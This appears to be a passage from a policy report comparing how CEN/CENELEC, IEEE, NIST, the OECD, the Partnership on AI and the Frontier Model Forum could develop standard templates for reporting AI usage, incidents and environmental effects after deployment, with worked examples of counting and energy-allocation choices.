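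A European draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, and then a formal vote. The AI standards were late, so CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote for some of them if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". When the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. This would be risky for a reporting template, because even if someone pointed out during the enquiry that the definition of a user was ambiguous, companies might still have to build their software around that definition and change it later.

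The first result was EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems at organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The public draft came out in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews such a standard before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed there, a company that follows it can presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. EN 18286 gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

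The AI Act requires a provider's quality management system to include post-market monitoring and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. An auditor could therefore use the standard to check whether a company has a process for collecting complaints. But a company can have an excellent process without publishing how many complaints it received.

CEN and CENELEC are also working on prEN 18229-1, a logging standard that entered its enquiry in May 2026. According to the German engineering association VDE, the standard's topics include logging for post-market monitoring and events for deployers to monitor. The draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its sensor readings or performance, from changes in its users or environment. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool might become less accurate because a scanner is wearing out, or because doctors have started using the tool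 on children. A log that recorded only the drop in accuracy would not show which was the cause.

The European draft refers to the international logging standard for further help. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) describes this as a division of labour between the two standards. A reporting template could work the same way, with international definitions and a European document that explains how to use them to comply with EU law.

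Companies have a strong interest in what these standards say and can send experts to help write them, but others can take part too. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. However, the European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from an organisation that had questioned the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts in JTC 21.

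### IEEE

IEEE is an international association of engineers. One of its committees asks the IEEE Standards Association to authorise a project, which normally has up to four years to finish. A working group writes the draft, and people or organisations that have joined a balloting group vote on it. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. Individuals vote on some projects and organisations on others, so an AI company could vote directly on an IEEE standard, which it could not do at ISO.

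IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for several audiences, including users, the public and accident investigators. For example, an investigator needs a record of what the system did before a crash, while a passenger needs a simple explanation.

A post-deployment template could borrow the idea of levels. For usage, the first level could require a worldwide total, the second a breakdown by country, and the third a breakdown by country and purpose. The provider of an open model could reach the first level for the copies it hosts. Even with levels, the figures would be comparable only if every provider counted the same thing.

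### NIST's draft templates

NIST's Zero Drafts project, announced in March 2025, prepares detailed drafts for standards organisations, since NIST cannot adopt an international standard by itself. NIST asks for ideas, chooses a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and revises the draft after public comments. It offered four topics and chose two: documentation of datasets and models, and testing and evaluation of AI.

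The first full draft on documentation, by Amironesei and Dunietz, came out in July 2026. Comments closed on 16 September, according to ANSI, which coordinates US standards (ANSI, 2026). NIST will submit the final version to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it, NIST will be one of many contributors and does not expect to maintain its own version.

The draft's basic template contains little about events after release, but its default profile goes further. These are its main fields on what happens after release:

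| Field | What it can contain | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring mechanisms | How the model's owner tracks performance, for example through logs or feedback | Recommended |
| Change log | Changes since deployment and the reasons for them | Optional |
| Post-deployment reports | Performance in use, major use cases, quantitative analyses and user feedback | Optional |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving the model and how the provider resolved them | Recommended if the model was in use before this version of the document |
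| Risk and impact analyses | Known risks and effects, with evidence | Recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one |

The draft therefore does cover the period after release, but a company could conform to the profile without publishing any figures on usage or incidents. The post-deployment field specifies no units or reporting period, so even a company that filled it in could write that its model was popular with students and programmers.

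A stricter profile could fix this. An organisation that certifies documents against a profile can also require the recommended fields. A group of large customers could then buy only models with certified documentation, which would give providers a commercial reason to complete it.

The draft's main weakness for this purpose is still that it excludes whole systems, and therefore many of the facts that arise after release. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center objected to this gap in the earlier outline.

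### The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process

In October 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for reporting on how companies follow the code. The framework's questions cover seven areas: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incident management, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

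Its first analysis, published in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Getting responses from such a range of companies is an achievement for a voluntary form, since they work under different laws and sell different products.

The answers are easier to compare than 20 separate company websites, but they mostly describe policies and practices. If one company writes that it reviews user reports every week and another that it has a dedicated team for them, both answers may be true and useful, but they don't show which company received more reports or resolved them faster. Companies also choose how much detail to give, so a long answer may reflect skilled writing more than a careful safety programme.

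The framework would be more useful for post-deployment reporting if the OECD added a few numerical fields, such as monthly users and the number of user reports a company reviewed. The OECD would not have to persuade companies to use a new channel. But some might stop answering if the questions became more revealing, and the OECD could not force them to continue. Its separate incident framework is more structured, but it too is voluntary.

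### The Partnership on AI's disclosure recommendations

The Partnership on AI wants companies to use existing reporting standards. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, is a guide to reporting on AI in financial and sustainability reports. It covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

The recommendations have four parts, following the structure of several existing standards. The first, governance, covers how a company's board and executives oversee AI. The second, strategy, covers how AI affects the business and how the company's strategy affects people and the environment. The third covers how the company finds and manages risks, opportunities and effects on others, and the fourth covers metrics and targets.

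A few of the draft's suggested questions would produce post-deployment figures that the current usage reports lack. One is what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI, such as employment decisions, critical infrastructure and mental health advice. A recruitment software company might earn 80% of its revenue from such uses even though they make up a tiny share of all AI conversations.

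The practical argument for this approach is that companies already have staff, software and auditors for formal reports. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* cites a KPMG finding that 96% of the world's 250 largest companies report on sustainability. The main standards have no dedicated AI topic, but they let companies report on AI as a separate topic or within existing ones. Under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), a company must add its own disclosure if the standards omit an important subject or don't cover it in enough detail.

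But these standards existed before the Partnership's guide and had not produced comparable figures on AI. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, reviewed the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 other companies. It found that 48% of the technology companies and 12% of the others covered AI's environmental harm. The same subject might appear in one company's financial report and another's sustainability report, and the reports contained few quantitative metrics.

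The Partnership's draft will not fix this on its own, because it suggests kinds of metrics without defining how to calculate them. It also accepts that many effects of AI don't suit numerical measurement, and leaves each company to decide which information is material. This is sensible for a bank that uses AI in a few minor ways, but it gives a chatbot provider too much choice about how to report basic facts such as the number of users.

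The Partnership on AI developed the draft with investors, companies, civil society groups and other experts, and describes it as a version for testing. The draft is not a new standard and creates no new requirements. The Partnership's process is broader than an industry group's, but it is not fully independent of industry because large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, helped found the organisation in 2016.

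### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. For instance, a company that finds a way around its own safeguards can warn the others before attackers try the same method on their models.

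The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on subjects such as safety evaluations, but not the sensitive information its members exchange. The OECD, by contrast, publishes everything it receives, but it receives few figures. Even when there is an agreed method, companies may not disclose their results. Google, for example, keeps its training compute secret.

Members of the Forum know what their logs contain, how their classifiers fail and which figures would be expensive to produce, and this knowledge would help any outside drafter. However, they also know which figures would embarrass them and could easily agree to leave those out.

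### How the bodies compare

The ratings below are judgements based on each body's procedures, membership and record.

| Body | Authority | Technical knowledge | Access to company data | Independence from AI companies | Speed | International reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Voluntary, but laws can refer to its standards | High | What experts volunteer | Medium | 45 months for the transparency taxonomy | Worldwide |
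| IEEE | Voluntary, but laws can refer to its standards | High | What experts volunteer | Medium | Up to four years per project | Worldwide |
| CEN/CENELEC | Listed standards help companies show compliance with EU law | High | What experts volunteer | Medium | Eight months from public draft to approval for EN 18286 | Europe |
| NIST | Voluntary | High | What contributors volunteer | High | 16 months from announcement to first full draft | United States, or worldwide if SC 42 adopts a draft |
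| OECD | Voluntary, with government backing | Medium on AI, high on statistics | Published answers | High | About 15 months from the G7 code to the form | Wide |
| Partnership on AI | Voluntary | High on documentation | What members and contributors volunteer | Medium | About a year from its review of company reports to a draft | International membership |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agreements among members | High on advanced models | Best of the seven | Low | Potentially fast | Mainly US companies |

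These times cover different stages, so they don't rank the bodies precisely. EN 18286 took eight months from public draft to approval, but JTC 21 had worked on it before the public draft. After 16 months, NIST had a draft that still needs to go through the international process.

None of these bodies can make a company report usage figures. CEN and CENELEC come closest, but their authority depends on legal duties that others create, and no EU law requires general reporting on AI usage.

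### The case for a single lead body

With one lead body, readers could combine the different kinds of information. Suppose an incident form lists 30 incidents involving one model from January to March, and a usage form records 60 million conversations from February to April in an app that runs on that model and two others. Even if both forms are accurate, nobody can use them to calculate the model's incident rate. A lead body could give both forms the same model identifiers and reporting periods.

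It could also reduce duplicate work. A provider would enter its name, product and model version only once, and a drafter could update the definition of a user everywhere with a single change. People who tried the TechOps templates worried about keeping several copies of the same information up to date, and separate forms from seven bodies would make that problem worse.

One argument against a lead body is that it would need many expert groups, and a dispute in one could hold up the rest. People who know how to measure a data centre's water use, for example, are unlikely to know how to classify conversations about self-harm. Another is that some of the work has already been done. The European Commission has a form for serious incidents involving the most capable models, and replacing it would take time and might not improve it.

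A short set of shared fields would provide most of the benefits of a lead body: the reporter, product, model version, period and unit. Separate bodies could write the rest. NIST's draft already requires enough information to identify the model, and its default profile has fields for the model and document versions. Other templates could reuse these fields, but somebody would have to add equivalent ones for applications.

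### Testing both approaches on usage

If ISO/IEC led work on a usage template from January 2027, preparing a full draft took 16 months, as it did for NIST, and the international process then took 30 months, the standard would appear in November 2030. The second stage might be faster because the draft would already be detailed. Even so, the drafters would have to guess in 2027 or 2028 how people will use AI agents two years later. ISO/IEC would be better suited to standardising definitions that companies had already used for a while.

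The Frontier Model Forum could probably produce a first version much faster. Its members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish detailed usage reports, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could count requests to open models on their cloud services. But a template written only by large US companies might not suit Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral well, and the members could leave total usage volume out of it.

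The OECD is the strongest candidate to lead work on a usage template. It already develops common definitions for national statistics on how businesses and households use digital technology, and several major AI providers have answered its Hiroshima questions. It could ask the Forum's members and open-model hosts for technical advice while keeping the final decision. It could publish companies' results, which ISO and NIST don't normally do.

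The template's writers would need to decide early whether to count use by model or by application. Suppose an app has 100 million conversations in a month. Model A answers in 70 million of them and model B in 50 million, including 20 million in which users switch between the two. Adding the models' figures gives 120 million, because it counts those 20 million conversations twice. The template could count conversations for the app and tokens for each model, since only one model produces each token of an answer. A profile of NIST's draft could include the models' figures, but the app would need a separate form.

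It therefore makes sense for one body to lead the drafting of a usage template, with help from several others. No existing standard defines the basic units, and if each group chose its own, their figures would remain as hard to compare as OpenAI's figures on messages and Anthropic's on conversations. The OECD's weakness is its lack of authority, since companies could ignore a form they disliked.

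### Testing both approaches on environmental effects

Environmental reporting already has much more to build on. The ISO/IEC 30134 series defines measures for data centres, including how much energy and water they use relative to the energy that reaches the computers. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting system, defines location-based and market-based emissions. Sustainability standards cover how a company reports its totals. A new lead body would mostly have to copy or compete with this work.

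The existing standards still leave a gap between a data centre and a particular AI model. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, of which 80 power computers and 20 go to cooling and power losses. One provider's computers use 20 GWh. If the host divides the overhead in proportion to computing energy, the provider's share is:

20 × (100 ÷ 80) = 25 GWh

If the host divides the overhead by floor space instead, and the provider occupies 10% of the floor, its share is:

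20 + (10% × 20) = 22 GWh

The first total is about 14% higher than the second, though the meter readings are the same. Readers normally couldn't tell which choice a company made from its sustainability report, because the report's total may also include offices, search engines and video services.

Engineers are better placed than investors or diplomats to write the missing rule for measuring AI systems' energy and water use. IEEE started a project, P7100, on measuring the environmental effects of AI systems, and ISO/IEC has data-centre standards that the rule could build on. NIST's default profile has no separate field for energy or water, but another profile could add one and refer to the chosen method. The Partnership on AI could then recommend the same method for company reports, so that a provider's figures for each model would add up to its total for AI.

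Dividing the work suits this template because each body can build on what it or another body has already done. The arrangement depends on the bodies agreeing where one calculation ends and the next begins. For example, if the engineering standard counted spare machines as part of a model's energy use and the company standard classed them as general overhead, a provider could follow both correctly and still count the same electricity twice.
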